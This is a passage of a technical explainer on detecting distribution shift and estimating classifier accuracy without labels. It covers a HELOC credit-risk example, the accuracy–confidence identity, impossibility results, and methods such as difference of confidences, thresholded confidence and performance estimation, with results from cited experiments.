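The WAUC for confidence is half the no-shift value. The test detects only falls in confidence, so the p-value of 1.0 here reflects a rise. Mean LogitGap rises from 1.81 to 2.14, and the median from 1.58 to 2.16. By the two-class formulas given earlier, the median probability of the more likely class rises from about 0.69 to 0.75.

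The scoring method probably didn't cause this rise. The guide uses out-of-bag scores for the training customers, which average over fewer trees. That would make those customers look more certain and so shrink the rise. Out-of-bag scores also tilt towards the wrong class, but this effect should be tiny with 7,683 customers.

The large p-value here means only that the confidence test did not find a fall in confidence. An older version of the guide, samesame's *Tutorial: Detecting Out-of-Distribution Customers with LogitGap*, treats a large p-value as a lack of evidence for an out-of-distribution shift, which can't be right here because every deployment customer has a risk estimate below the entire training range.

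### How risk and confidence can both rise

Predicted risk is the probability the model assigns to one particular outcome, while confidence is the probability it assigns to the more likely of the two outcomes. Confidence is lowest when the predicted risk is 50% and rises as the risk moves toward 0% or 100%. The table shows what happens when every customer in a population has the same predicted risk.

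| Predicted risk in training | Predicted risk in deployment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Falls from 0.90 to 0.70 |
| 25% | 75% | Stays at 0.75 |
| 45% | 75% | Rises from 0.55 to 0.75 |

HELOC resembles the last row. The training customers are a fairly even mix of people who defaulted and people who repaid, so many have predicted risks near 50%. The deployment customers mostly have high predicted risks, and the forest's predictions for them are more confident.

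At a bank with much safer customers, the same deterioration would probably lower confidence, as in the first row. So HELOC doesn't show that confidence generally rises when customers become riskier.

### Why a forest can be confident outside its training range

A random forest does not necessarily become less certain about customers outside its training range, because of how its trees divide the data.

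Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold that lies between two of that feature's values in the training data. The lowest risk estimate in the training population is 64, so every threshold on the risk estimate is above 64. At each of these splits, a customer with an estimate of 40 takes the same branch as a customer with an estimate of 64. If their other features match, the forest predicts the same risk for both.

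The forest scored all 2,188 deployment customers as if their risk estimate were 64. Its confidence depended on how consistently the most similar training customers had defaulted or repaid. If 75% of them had defaulted, the forest would give a new customer a risk of about 0.75 whether that customer's estimate was 63 or 40.

Other models can become more confident as customers move further from the training data. Suppose a logistic regression predicts log-odds of default of 0.1 × (70 − x) for a customer with risk estimate x. The predicted probability of default is 0.65 at x = 64 and 0.95 at x = 40, which is further from the training data. The model has no data to show whether the trend continues that far.

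An isolation forest would have the same problem as the random forest, since it also places its cuts within the range of the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance would keep growing as the estimate fell, so it would be better at detecting these customers, provided the other columns didn't mask the difference.

Another approach is to compare only the kinds of customers found in both populations. If confidence has fallen even among them, unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation. samesame's *How-to: Use source reweighting for adverse-shift testing* partly does this by giving less weight to training customers who look unlike anyone in deployment. It applies the method to predicted risk in the same HELOC split, where the two populations don't truly overlap. Reweighting can emphasise the training customers just above the cutoff, but it can't supply any with an estimate of 63 or below.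 The method would make more sense for a bank whose old and new customers overlap.

### Was the credit model less accurate?

We can't tell from these tests what a fall or rise in confidence means, because none of them uses the deployment customers' outcomes. samesame's *How to: Monitor prediction errors with per-sample scores* does use outcomes, but it divides the HELOC customers at random into 6,909 for training and 2,962 for testing. Both groups have a default rate of 52.03%, so the example doesn't show how well a model trained on safer customers works on riskier ones.

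That guide measures each customer's error by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The mean score is 0.1806 in training and 0.1830 in testing, and D-SOS gives a WAUC of 0.0846 and a p-value of 0.27. *Log-loss*, the negative log of the probability given to the true outcome, gives the same WAUC because both errors shrink as that probability grows, so they rank the customers identically. We'd expect this result from a random split, so it is useful mainly as a check that the test doesn't raise a false alarm.

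The code in the credit-risk guide stores the deployment customers' outcome labels for the risk-based split but never uses them. Computing the forest's accuracy would take one more line of code.

We can at least estimate the default rate in each population. Gardner and colleagues used the same cutoff of 63, and in their large test sample of customers above the cutoff, 56.9% repaid their loans. OpenML lists 5,136 customers who defaulted and 4,735 who repaid. If the same share of all 7,683 customers above the cutoff repaid, about 3,310 of them defaulted, which leaves about 1,825 defaults among the other 2,188. The default rate would then be about 43% in training and 83% in deployment.

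The forest was therefore right to predict higher risk, as a perfect model would have done. An older version of the credit guide, samesame's *Tutorial: Monitoring a Credit Risk Model for Shift*, presents the rise in predicted risk as a test for "performance degradation" and concludes that the predictions are worse. Higher predicted risk is bad news for the lender, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

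Accuracy may even have risen. The high WAUC suggests that the forest predicted default for most of the deployment customers, and predicting it for all of them would have been right about 83% of the time. In training, the forest's median confidence was 0.69, so if it was roughly calibrated, its accuracy there was probably around 70%. The forest may also have been underconfident in deployment. Its median confidence there was 0.75, which seems low when 83% of the group defaulted. This could be because the forest treated everyone as if their estimate were 64.

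High accuracy wouldn't necessarily make the forest useful. It can't distinguish a customer with a risk estimate of 40 from one with an estimate of 63 using that estimate, so it may be poor at ranking the new customers by risk. A lender who wanted to find the 17% who would repay might still need a new model.

Gardner and colleagues measured accuracy across this cutoff, but their sample sizes show that they did so in the opposite direction, training on the riskier customers and testing on the safer ones. The accuracy of their baseline, a tree-based model, fell by 22.6 percentage points.

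Eight of the twelve models tested on HELOC had an accuracy of 74.5% on the riskier customers and 43.1% on the safer ones. These accuracies equal the default rates in the two test samples, so the eight models appear to have predicted default for everyone. A model that gave every customer a 75% risk of default would have had the same accuracies, and its confidence would have stayed at 0.75 while its accuracy fell by 31 points.

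### Predicted risk, confidence and error as signals

The three signals in the guides address different questions:

| Signal | What a rise means | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | The model expects more bad outcomes | No |
| Confidence | The model gives its preferred answers a higher probability | No |
| Prediction error | The predicted probabilities were further from what happened | Yes |

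For a lender, predicted risk may be the most useful signal before any labels arrive. If the predictions are accurate, a sharp rise means greater losses are likely, and the lender may want to charge more or approve fewer loans. Confidence would be a poor substitute, since a rise in confidence could mean that a customer is more likely to default. But a rise in predicted risk alone is not a reason to retrain the model.

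Many classifiers have no output that is bad in itself. If a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs, predicting more dogs isn't a problem, so confidence may be the only thing to monitor. A newer version of the confidence guide, samesame's *How to: Monitor model confidence*, notes that a model can be confidently wrong, confidently risky or confidently stable.

Prediction error is closest to what the user wants to know, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose a model classifies every case correctly, but its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Its mean Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, and a test on errors would easily detect that rise, even though accuracy stays at 100%.

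One could also train a second model to predict the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this with random forests on several datasets, including HELOC. The second model learns from labelled cases but needs no labels in deployment. It may be able to separate the largest errors from the smallest even if it estimates their size badly. But its output still depends only on the inputs, and without new labels it is hard to know whether it remains reliable after a shift.

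### Can predicted risk shift when the inputs don't?

The credit-risk guide ends with a table of recommended actions based on whether the domain-classifier test and D-SOS are significant. If only D-SOS is significant, the samesame interpretation is concept drift, also called concept shift.

This doesn't work for predicted risk, because a fixed model's label-free scores keep the same distribution for as long as the inputs do.

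If D-SOS is significant and the domain-classifier test isn't, there are several likelier explanations:

- The inputs changed, but the domain classifier missed it. It has to search through 23 columns, while D-SOS looks at one number that already combines the columns most relevant to default. In the image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, a domain-classifier test also detected fewer shifts than a test on the model's outputs.
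- The model uses a column that the domain classifier didn't receive.
- Someone updated the model or its data processing between scoring the two populations.
- The training scores were unfair, for example because the model had already seen those customers.
- D-SOS raised a false alarm.

The guide's interpretation would make more sense if the scores were prediction errors, because these depend on the outcomes. If errors rise while the inputs stay the same, plausible explanations include concept shift and a change in how people record the labels.

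If a recession made customers with the same credit records twice as likely to default, and the mix of records stayed the same, both label-free tests would usually be nonsignificant. The guide's table recommends continuing as normal when both tests are nonsignificant.

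## When does a fall in confidence imply a fall in accuracy?

A fall in mean confidence equals the fall in accuracy only if the calibration gap stays the same. This follows from the definition of the gap.

### The accuracy–confidence identity

Let C be a model's mean confidence on a population, A its accuracy there, and G its calibration gap. By definition G = C − A, so A = C − G. Subtracting the training values from the deployment values gives

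A_dep − A_train = (C_dep − C_train) − (G_dep − G_train)

The change in accuracy is the change in mean confidence minus the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.74 while the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.66. The confidence scores show only six points of that nine-point drop.

The identity holds for any model and any shift, provided confidence is expressed as a probability. A hospital can calculate C_train, A_train and G_train from labelled cases that the model didn't see, and C_dep from the model's outputs in use. The only unknown on the right-hand side is G_dep, which requires labels for deployment cases.

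A fall in confidence can imply a fall in accuracy even if the gap between them (confidence minus accuracy) changes. If confidence falls by six points, accuracy must also have fallen unless the gap shrank by six points or more. If the model is at least as overconfident as before, accuracy has fallen by at least six points.

### What keeps the gap constant

Let c(x) be the model's confidence on input x, and r(x) the probability that its answer is right. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses r(x) to measure a model's reliability because it reflects noise in the data, flaws in the model and the effects of a shift. The calibration gap is the average of c(x) − r(x) over a population.

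Covariate shift changes only the mix of inputs, so r(x) stays the same. If t(x) and d(x) are the shares of training and deployment cases with input x, then

G_dep − G_train = Σ [c(x) − r(x)] · [d(x) − t(x)]

where the sum runs over all inputs. If the model's probabilities are right at every input, c(x) = r(x) and the sum is zero. Covariate shift and correct probabilities together therefore guarantee that accuracy falls by exactly as much as mean confidence. The sum is also zero if the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere.

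"Every input" includes kinds of input that appear only in deployment, where the model had no data to learn the right probability.

Calibration on the training population only requires the model to be right 90% of the time among all cases with confidence 0.9. Those cases can include some on which it is always right and others on which it is right 80% of the time. If the proportions of these cases change in deployment, the gap between confidence and accuracy changes too.

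### Four outcomes from one calibrated model

Suppose a model's confidence depends only on whether a scan is sharp or blurred, but its accuracy also depends on whether the patient is an inpatient. The input includes the patient's status, but the model has failed to learn from it.

| | Confidence | Accuracy, outpatients | Accuracy, inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp scan | 0.9 | 100% | 80% |
| Blurred scan | 0.7 | 80% | 60% |

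In training, half of the scans are blurred, and half of the patients with each kind of scan are inpatients. With these proportions, the model is right for 90% of sharp scans and 70% of blurred ones, so it is perfectly calibrated. The table shows what happens when the proportions change and everything else stays the same.

| Population | Blurred scans | Inpatients | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
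|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Confidence falls with accuracy | 70% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Confidence falls, accuracy holds | 70% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Confidence holds, accuracy falls | 50% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Confidence rises, accuracy falls | 30% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

All four are covariate shifts, and the model was perfectly calibrated on the training population. If it had given the right probability for each of the four kinds of patient, its mean confidence would have equaled its accuracy in every row.

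The two populations in which confidence falls have identical scores, with 30% of patients at 0.9 and 70% at 0.7. With 100 cases from each population in these proportions, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for both, although accuracy fell by four points in one and not at all in the other. In the last row, the same test would give a p-value close to 1.

### Why no label-free test works for every shift

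Better scores or more data can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a hospital receives the same patients with the same test results in two scenarios. The model is right for 80% of them in the first, as in training, but for 50% in the second, where the labels follow a different rule. A fixed model gives the same outputs in both scenarios, so any detection method that uses only the training data and the new inputs also gives the same result.

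If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the world where accuracy has held, it detects the loss only 5% of the time in the world where accuracy has fallen. Estimating accuracy directly doesn't help, because any estimate must be wrong by at least 15 points in one of the two worlds, however much unlabelled patient data the hospital collects.

The argument also applies when the inputs have visibly changed. In the invented hospital from the first section, 10% of patients under 65 and 50% of older patients are ill, and there are 500 younger and 300 older patients. Suppose the model knows these risks and predicts illness for everyone aged 65 or over. Its accuracy is 75%. The hospital then sees 400 patients from each age group, which could have happened in at least two ways:

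- **Covariate shift.** The risks at each age are unchanged, so the model is right for 90% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. Its accuracy falls to 70%.
- **Label shift.** Half the patients are now ill. In training the model was right for 75% of ill patients and 75% of well ones, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

Mean confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.70 in both cases, so without an assumption about the type of shift, the hospital cannot tell whether accuracy also fell.

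Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved more generally that a method that works for every possible classifier can determine accuracy in deployment only if the training data, the new inputs and our assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. If they leave two, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

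### The 2026 result on prediction sets

A related result concerns *prediction sets*, which list several plausible labels for a case instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers sets that must be reliable for each class separately. For example, a hospital might require each disease to appear in the sets of at least 90% of the patients who have it. A typical method gives each patient a score for each disease, higher when the disease seems less likely, and lists every disease whose score is below that disease's threshold.

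Suppose there are 1,000 new patients, and the model assigns a low probability of disease to 100 of them. Among the other 900, 50 have the disease. The inputs are the same whether none of those 100 patients has the disease or all of them do.

In the second world, 150 patients have the disease, so at least 135 of their sets must include it. Even if the rule lists the disease for all 50 patients outside the group of 100, it must also list it for at least 85 within the group. The rule's inputs are the same in both worlds, so it also lists the disease for those 85 in the first world, where none of them has it.

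Han and colleagues prove that this always makes the sets larger than necessary in one of the worlds, by an average of at least

m(θ − α)/θ labels per patient

where m is the share of patients in the doubtful group, θ is the share of patients with the disease who belong to that group in the second world, and α is the share of patients with the disease whose sets may leave it out. Here m = 0.1, θ = 2/3 and α = 0.1, which gives 0.085, or 85 unnecessary labels per 1,000 patients. The result covers rules that make random choices and holds with unlimited unlabelled data.

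This result concerns the size of prediction sets, not accuracy, but it too arises because the new inputs don't reveal which patients have which labels. Han and colleagues stress that their result applies when the shift is unrestricted, and that assumptions linking the two populations can make label-free guarantees possible.

### Assumptions that restore some inference

**Covariate shift.** If r(x) is unchanged and deployment contains no new kinds of input, accuracy in deployment is a reweighted average of results on labelled cases from the training population. Each case gets the weight d(x)/t(x), so inputs that have become twice as common count twice as much. In the last row of the scan example, this weighting would give the correct accuracy of 76%, even though confidence rose.

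Under **label shift**, the class mix changes but the cases within each class do not. The model's accuracy within each class therefore stays the same, and we need only the new class mix to calculate its overall accuracy. The previous section estimated this mix for two classes from the share of cases that the model assigns to each. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) estimates it for any number of classes by inverting the model's *confusion matrix*, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. This works only if the model's predictions differ enough between classes for the matrix to have an inverse.

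Han and colleagues also mention a limit on how much more common any combination of input and label can become. If no combination becomes more than Λ times as common in deployment as in training, neither the error rate nor the accuracy can be more than Λ times its training value. For example, if a model has 75% accuracy in training and Λ = 1.2, its error rate in deployment can be at most 30%, so its accuracy must be at least 70%. Its accuracy can be at most 90%.

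A limit on the change in r(x) is more useful for deciding whether accuracy has fallen. If reweighting predicts a fall of 8 points, and we assume that r(x) has changed by at most 3 points at any input, then accuracy has fallen by between 5 and 11 points.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a different assumption, allowing the labels and a small number of input features to shift together.

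Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. In the invented hospital, a quarter of well patients and three quarters of ill ones are 65 or over. Under pure label shift, the overall share of older patients must lie between those figures, so a share of 80% would rule out pure label shift. A share of 50% is consistent with both covariate shift and label shift. Inputs alone cannot confirm that r(x) is unchanged, so the case for covariate shift must rest on knowledge of how the data arose.

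### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

Several methods use confidence to estimate accuracy in deployment. Each needs labelled cases from the training population for setup or calibration. The table shows when each estimate is exact.

| Method | Estimate of accuracy in deployment | Exact when |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | C_dep | The gap in deployment is zero |
| Difference of confidences | A_train − (C_train − C_dep) | The gap is the same as in training |
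| Average thresholded confidence | Share of cases with confidence above a threshold | Mistakes above the threshold equal right answers below it |
| Confidence-based performance estimation | Expected number of right answers, divided by the number of cases | The gap in deployment is zero |

These conditions apply to whole populations. In a finite batch, chance adds some error. If the model is calibrated in deployment and the cases are independent, the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of c(1 − c) over the cases. For 100 patients, 30 with confidence 0.9 and 70 with 0.7, the variance is 17.4, so accuracy should be within about eight points of 76% in 95% of such batches. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, use the exact distribution of the number of right answers to build such intervals. The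 intervals don't allow for error from an unknown calibration gap, which collecting more cases doesn't reduce.

#### Difference of confidences

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) observe that a model's average confidence is often well above its accuracy. The simplest version of their method estimates accuracy in deployment by subtracting the fall in confidence from the accuracy in training. This estimate is correct if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant, even if the gap is large.

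Suppose a network has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80 in training, and its mean confidence falls to 0.84 in deployment. Average confidence gives an estimated deployment accuracy of 0.84, which is higher than the accuracy in training. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in confidence from the training accuracy, which gives 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

Garg and colleagues give this rule as a formula for the error rate, but they reverse the sign of the confidence term, so the printed formula would predict fewer errors when confidence falls.

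When the populations are large enough to ignore chance, difference of confidences estimates accuracy better than average confidence whenever the gap between average confidence and accuracy keeps its sign and remains more than half its original size. If the gap in the example shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, true accuracy is 0.76, so difference of confidences is off by two points and average confidence by eight. This condition is weaker than the one Kivimäki and colleagues state, which requires the model to become even more over- or underconfident.

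Guillory and colleagues' main version allows the gap between confidence and accuracy to change. They create shifted datasets from labelled images, for example by blurring them, and fit a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. If accuracy fell 1.5 times as far as confidence on those datasets, the six-point fall above would imply a nine-point fall in accuracy, to 0.71. This assumes that the ratio is the same in deployment as on the artificial shifts.

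#### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues choose a threshold so that, in the training population, the share of cases with confidence below it equals the error rate. They estimate the deployment error rate as the share of deployment cases below the same threshold. They measure confidence with either the maximum probability or entropy.

To see when this works, split both quantities at the threshold:

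- Error rate = (wrong and below) + (wrong and above)
- Share below = (wrong and below) + (right and below)

The estimate is correct when the share of all cases that are wrong and above the threshold equals the share that are right and below it. The threshold makes these shares equal in training, but a shift can change one more than the other.

Suppose a model's probabilities are right at every input. Of 100 training patients, 10 have a confidence of 0.5, 50 have 0.9 and 40 have 1.0, so the expected number of errors is 5 + 5 = 10. Average thresholded confidence sets a threshold so that the number of patients below it equals the number of errors, and any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 does this. In deployment, the numbers of patients at the three confidence levels change to 30, 40 and 30. The method now estimates 30 errors, or an accuracy of 0.70, but the expected number is 15 + 4 = 19. Average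 confidence gives the correct accuracy, 0.81.

The method can also succeed when the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model that uses two features, one that always indicates the right label and one that tends to agree with it. Errors and confidences below the threshold both occur only when the second feature is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 20 of 100 training cases, giving 10 errors and 10 confidences below the threshold. If it is wrong in 40 of 100 deployment cases, both counts double to 20 and the estimate is still correct.

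This depends on the reliable feature having the same distribution within each class as before. If its range shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy.

#### Confidence-based performance estimation

This method treats each predicted probability as the chance that the patient is ill and adds up the expected numbers of right and wrong answers. *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* describes the procedure used in NannyML, a monitoring package. Suppose a model gives five patients risks of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and predicts illness for any risk above 0.5.

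| | Predicted ill (0.9, 0.7) | Predicted well (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number ill | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Expected number well | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The expected number of right answers is 1.6 + 2.3 = 3.9, so the estimated accuracy is 0.78, which is the mean confidence. The advantage of the method is that the table also gives estimates of other measures. For example, the model finds an estimated 1.6 of 2.3 ill patients, or 70%.

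The probabilities have to be calibrated in deployment. NannyML recalibrates them on labelled reference data if that helps, but this calibrates them only for the reference population. Its documentation says that the method handles covariate shift well, and treats an unchanged relation between input and label as equivalent to continued calibration. But in the last row of the scan example, the relation is unchanged and the probabilities are no longer calibrated, so the method would overestimate accuracy by eight points.

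Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, address this by recalibrating the probabilities for the deployment population:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell labelled reference cases from deployment cases.
2. Use its output to estimate the weight d(x)/t(x) for each reference case.
3. Refit the calibration on the reference cases with these weights.
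4. Apply confidence-based performance estimation to the recalibrated deployment probabilities.

In the last row of the scan example, 90% of patients are inpatients instead of 50%, so each inpatient gets nine times the weight of an outpatient with the same kind of scan. The recalibrated confidence is 0.82 for sharp scans and 0.62 for blurred ones. With 70% sharp scans, the mean confidence is 0.76, which equals the true accuracy. Białek and colleagues prove that, for measures such as accuracy that average a value over cases, the estimate's error is no larger than the calibration error that remains in deployment.

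They also prove that predictions can stay calibrated after a shift without this adjustment if they are already calibrated under the relevant reweighting of the training data, which is a form of *multicalibration*. In the scan example, calibrating predictions separately for inpatients and outpatients within each kind of scan would be enough.

None of these adjustments helps if r(x) changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can then stay high for answers that have become wrong. Also, if a two-class model picks the more likely class, its confidence is always at least 0.5, so the accuracy calculated by confidence-based performance estimation can't fall below 50%, even if the model is wrong for nine patients out of ten.

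### Why D-SOS gives no accuracy estimate

D-SOS uses only the order of the scores, so its result doesn't show how far confidence has fallen. Suppose every training confidence lies between 0.80 and 0.81. The WAUC is at its maximum of 1/3 whether the deployment confidences are all 0.79 or all 0.55. Difference of confidences would predict a fall in accuracy of one or two points in the first case and about 25 in the second.

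A D-SOS result can be significant even when mean confidence has risen. Suppose 80% of deployment cases have a confidence of 0.79 and the other 20% have 0.99. The WAUC is 0.267, far above the 0.105 needed for significance with 100 cases from each population, but mean confidence has risen from about 0.805 in training to 0.83 in deployment. Anyone drawing conclusions about accuracy should therefore report both mean confidences alongside the WAUC.

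## How closely does confidence follow accuracy in experiments?

When a shift lowers accuracy, confidence usually falls too, but by less. How much less depends on the model and on what changed in the data.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

A classifier trained to recognize dogs from images of some breeds should still answer "dog" when shown other breeds. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured how such unfamiliar subtypes affect accuracy and confidence. They trained image classifiers to name broad categories using only some subtypes of each, then tested them on new images of those subtypes and images of the omitted ones. Their largest benchmark, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes used in training and 3,872 left out.

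Accuracy on unseen subtypes was 29 to 40 points lower in the CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and BREEDS benchmarks, and 7 to 13 points lower in iNaturalist, where the subtypes are species. Mean confidence was only 2 to 16 points lower. Each figure comes from one training run, but a second run gave similar calibration gaps.

Here are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet-25:

| | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Change in points |
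|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% | −30.3 |
| Mean confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% | −11.1 |
| Calibration gap | 2.4 points | 21.6 points | +19.2 |

Accuracy fell by 30.3 points but confidence fell by only 11.1, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose by 19.2 points. Difference of confidences subtracts only the fall in confidence from the original accuracy, so it would estimate accuracy at 79.9%, 19.2 points too high. It would overestimate accuracy in all 22 of the study's comparisons, by 5 to 28 points.

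If unseen subtypes made up only 10% of the deployment population, accuracy would fall by 3 points and confidence by 1.1, still only about a third as much.

### Detecting a shift, sizing the loss and finding the errors

Confidence was much better at detecting this shift than at measuring the drop in accuracy. A random image of an unseen subtype had lower confidence than a random image of a familiar one 72% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.72. A test with 100 cases from each population would almost never miss a shift this large, because an AUC of 0.567 is enough for significance at that sample size. If only 10% of deployment cases were unseen subtypes, the AUC would be 0.522, and the test would need about 2,000 cases from each population to detect the shift 80% of the time.

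Identifying individual unfamiliar images was much harder. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, maximum probability flagged only 12 to 16% of images from unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25 and BREEDS, and 6% in iNaturalist.

Finding the network's mistakes is different from detecting unseen subtypes, because the network classifies many images of unseen subtypes correctly and some images of familiar ones incorrectly. On familiar subtypes, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. On unseen subtypes, this fell to 78%. A user who accepted only confident answers would therefore let through more errors on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones.

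Researchers often confuse finding a classifier's mistakes with finding unfamiliar inputs. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise work that aims to do the first but tests only the second. They compared how well many scores find mistakes under several kinds of shift, and maximum probability did best overall. Its weakness on unseen subtypes is therefore no reason to expect the alternatives to do much better.

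Su and colleagues also tested a score that did worse even at detecting the shift: each image's distance from the nearest class centre in the network's internal features. By this score, unseen subtypes were slightly *less* unusual than familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.45 on ImageNet-25. A one-sided test on distance would not have detected the shift, although accuracy fell by 30 points. Su and colleagues think the network gave the subtypes similar features, much as the network in Li and colleagues' experiment did for dogs and cats.

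### Corrupted images

Su and colleagues also tested whether corrupting the images produces as large a gap between the fall in accuracy and the fall in confidence. They applied 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to images of familiar subtypes and looked for the severity at which each one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes had. The corruption column averages the results for the corruptions that could match that drop.

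| Benchmark | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost, unseen subtypes | Confidence lost, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | about 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| BREEDS, living things | about 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| BREEDS, objects | about 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist | about 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

When inputs were corrupted, confidence fell roughly 60% as far as accuracy. It followed accuracy more closely than it did for unseen subtypes, but difference of confidences would still underestimate the drop in accuracy by about 40%.

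We can also use these figures to test the regression that Guillory and colleagues proposed, which learns from artificial shifts how far accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. On ImageNet-25, corruption lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points for each point of confidence. That ratio predicts a fall of 17 points on the unseen subtypes, but accuracy fell 30. The regression helps, but a ratio learned from one kind of shift doesn't hold for the other.

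How closely confidence follows accuracy also depends on the kind of corruption. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. On the four kinds of noise, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, so a user can't assume that confidence will follow accuracy just because the images are visibly worse.

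They also measured the errors of accuracy estimates, using four other networks and six corruptions. Estimates from average thresholded confidence were off by a mean of 4.9 points, and those from average confidence by 9.1. These networks had calibration errors of at most 1.7 points on clean images, so difference of confidences would have given nearly the same estimates as average confidence. An error of 5 points may be acceptable if accuracy has fallen by 30 points, but it is too large for detecting a fall of 3.

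### What did the 0.94 alarm detect?

The most encouraging result in Kalita and Singh's paper is a balanced accuracy of 0.94 for a shift alarm based on maximum probability. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of how often the alarm sounds when it should and how often it stays silent when it should. Kalita and Singh chose the alarm's threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others.

However, the paper gives this result in one sentence and never defines when the alarm should sound. If it should sound whenever the images are corrupted, 0.94 measures how well confidence detects corruption and isn't evidence about accuracy. If it should sound only when accuracy has dropped by some amount, the evidence still covers only corruptions, and an alarm tuned on them could easily miss a similar drop in accuracy from unseen subtypes, where confidence falls about half as far.

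The paper's main question is whether a user can do better by making small changes to each image, such as a 2-degree rotation or a slight blur, and checking whether the answer stays the same. An alarm based on this *consistency* had a balanced accuracy of only 0.72. Consistency was also worse than maximum probability at finding individual errors on clean images, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.88 across 16 combinations of network and dataset.

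Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. Let γ be the top logit's lead over the runner-up, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the image changes. The answer can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of that vector. The lead γ is already available from the original output, so consistency adds information only if right and wrong answers with the same lead tend to have different values of ‖Δ‖. They hardly did. Among images with similar leads, ‖Δ‖ separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.515.

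Noise was an exception. On noisy images, a score based on blurring alone found errors with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But when the researchers trained a combined error detector on other families of corruption and tested it on noise, adding consistency improved the AUC by only 0.002, so the gain depended on having labelled examples of noise.

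### Adding the spread of predictions across classes

Guillory and colleagues found in 2021 that changes in confidence predicted changes in accuracy better than standard measures of the distance between datasets did. A year later, Garg and colleagues reported that average thresholded confidence estimated accuracy more closely than earlier methods, including difference of confidences. Later work found that both methods can work well for one network and badly for another, even on the same images.

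Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested 12 scores on networks for three image tasks, each with many corrupted test sets. For each network they computed R², the share of variation in accuracy across test sets that a straight-line fit to the score explains. The table gives averages over three to five networks.

| Test sets | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
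|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.992 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions using 3D scene information | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

Some large failures don't show up in the averages. For a network called ConvNeXt, average thresholded confidence had an R² of 0.98 on the 3D corruptions but 0.41 on the ordinary ones.

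The *nuclear norm* combines confidence with the spread of predictions across classes. To calculate it, put the predicted probabilities in a matrix with one row for each of n cases and one column for each of k classes. Then add up the matrix's singular values and divide by √(n · min(n, k)). With two classes and an even number of cases, it works out as follows:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Nuclear norm |
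|---|---|---|
| Certain, with half the cases in each class | 1 | 1 |
| Certain, with every case in the same class | 1 | 0.71 |
| 50/50 for every case | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mean confidence is the same for the first two rows, but the nuclear norm is different. This difference is useful because a network under shift may assign most images to a few classes. If the true classes are equally common, many of those predictions must be wrong.

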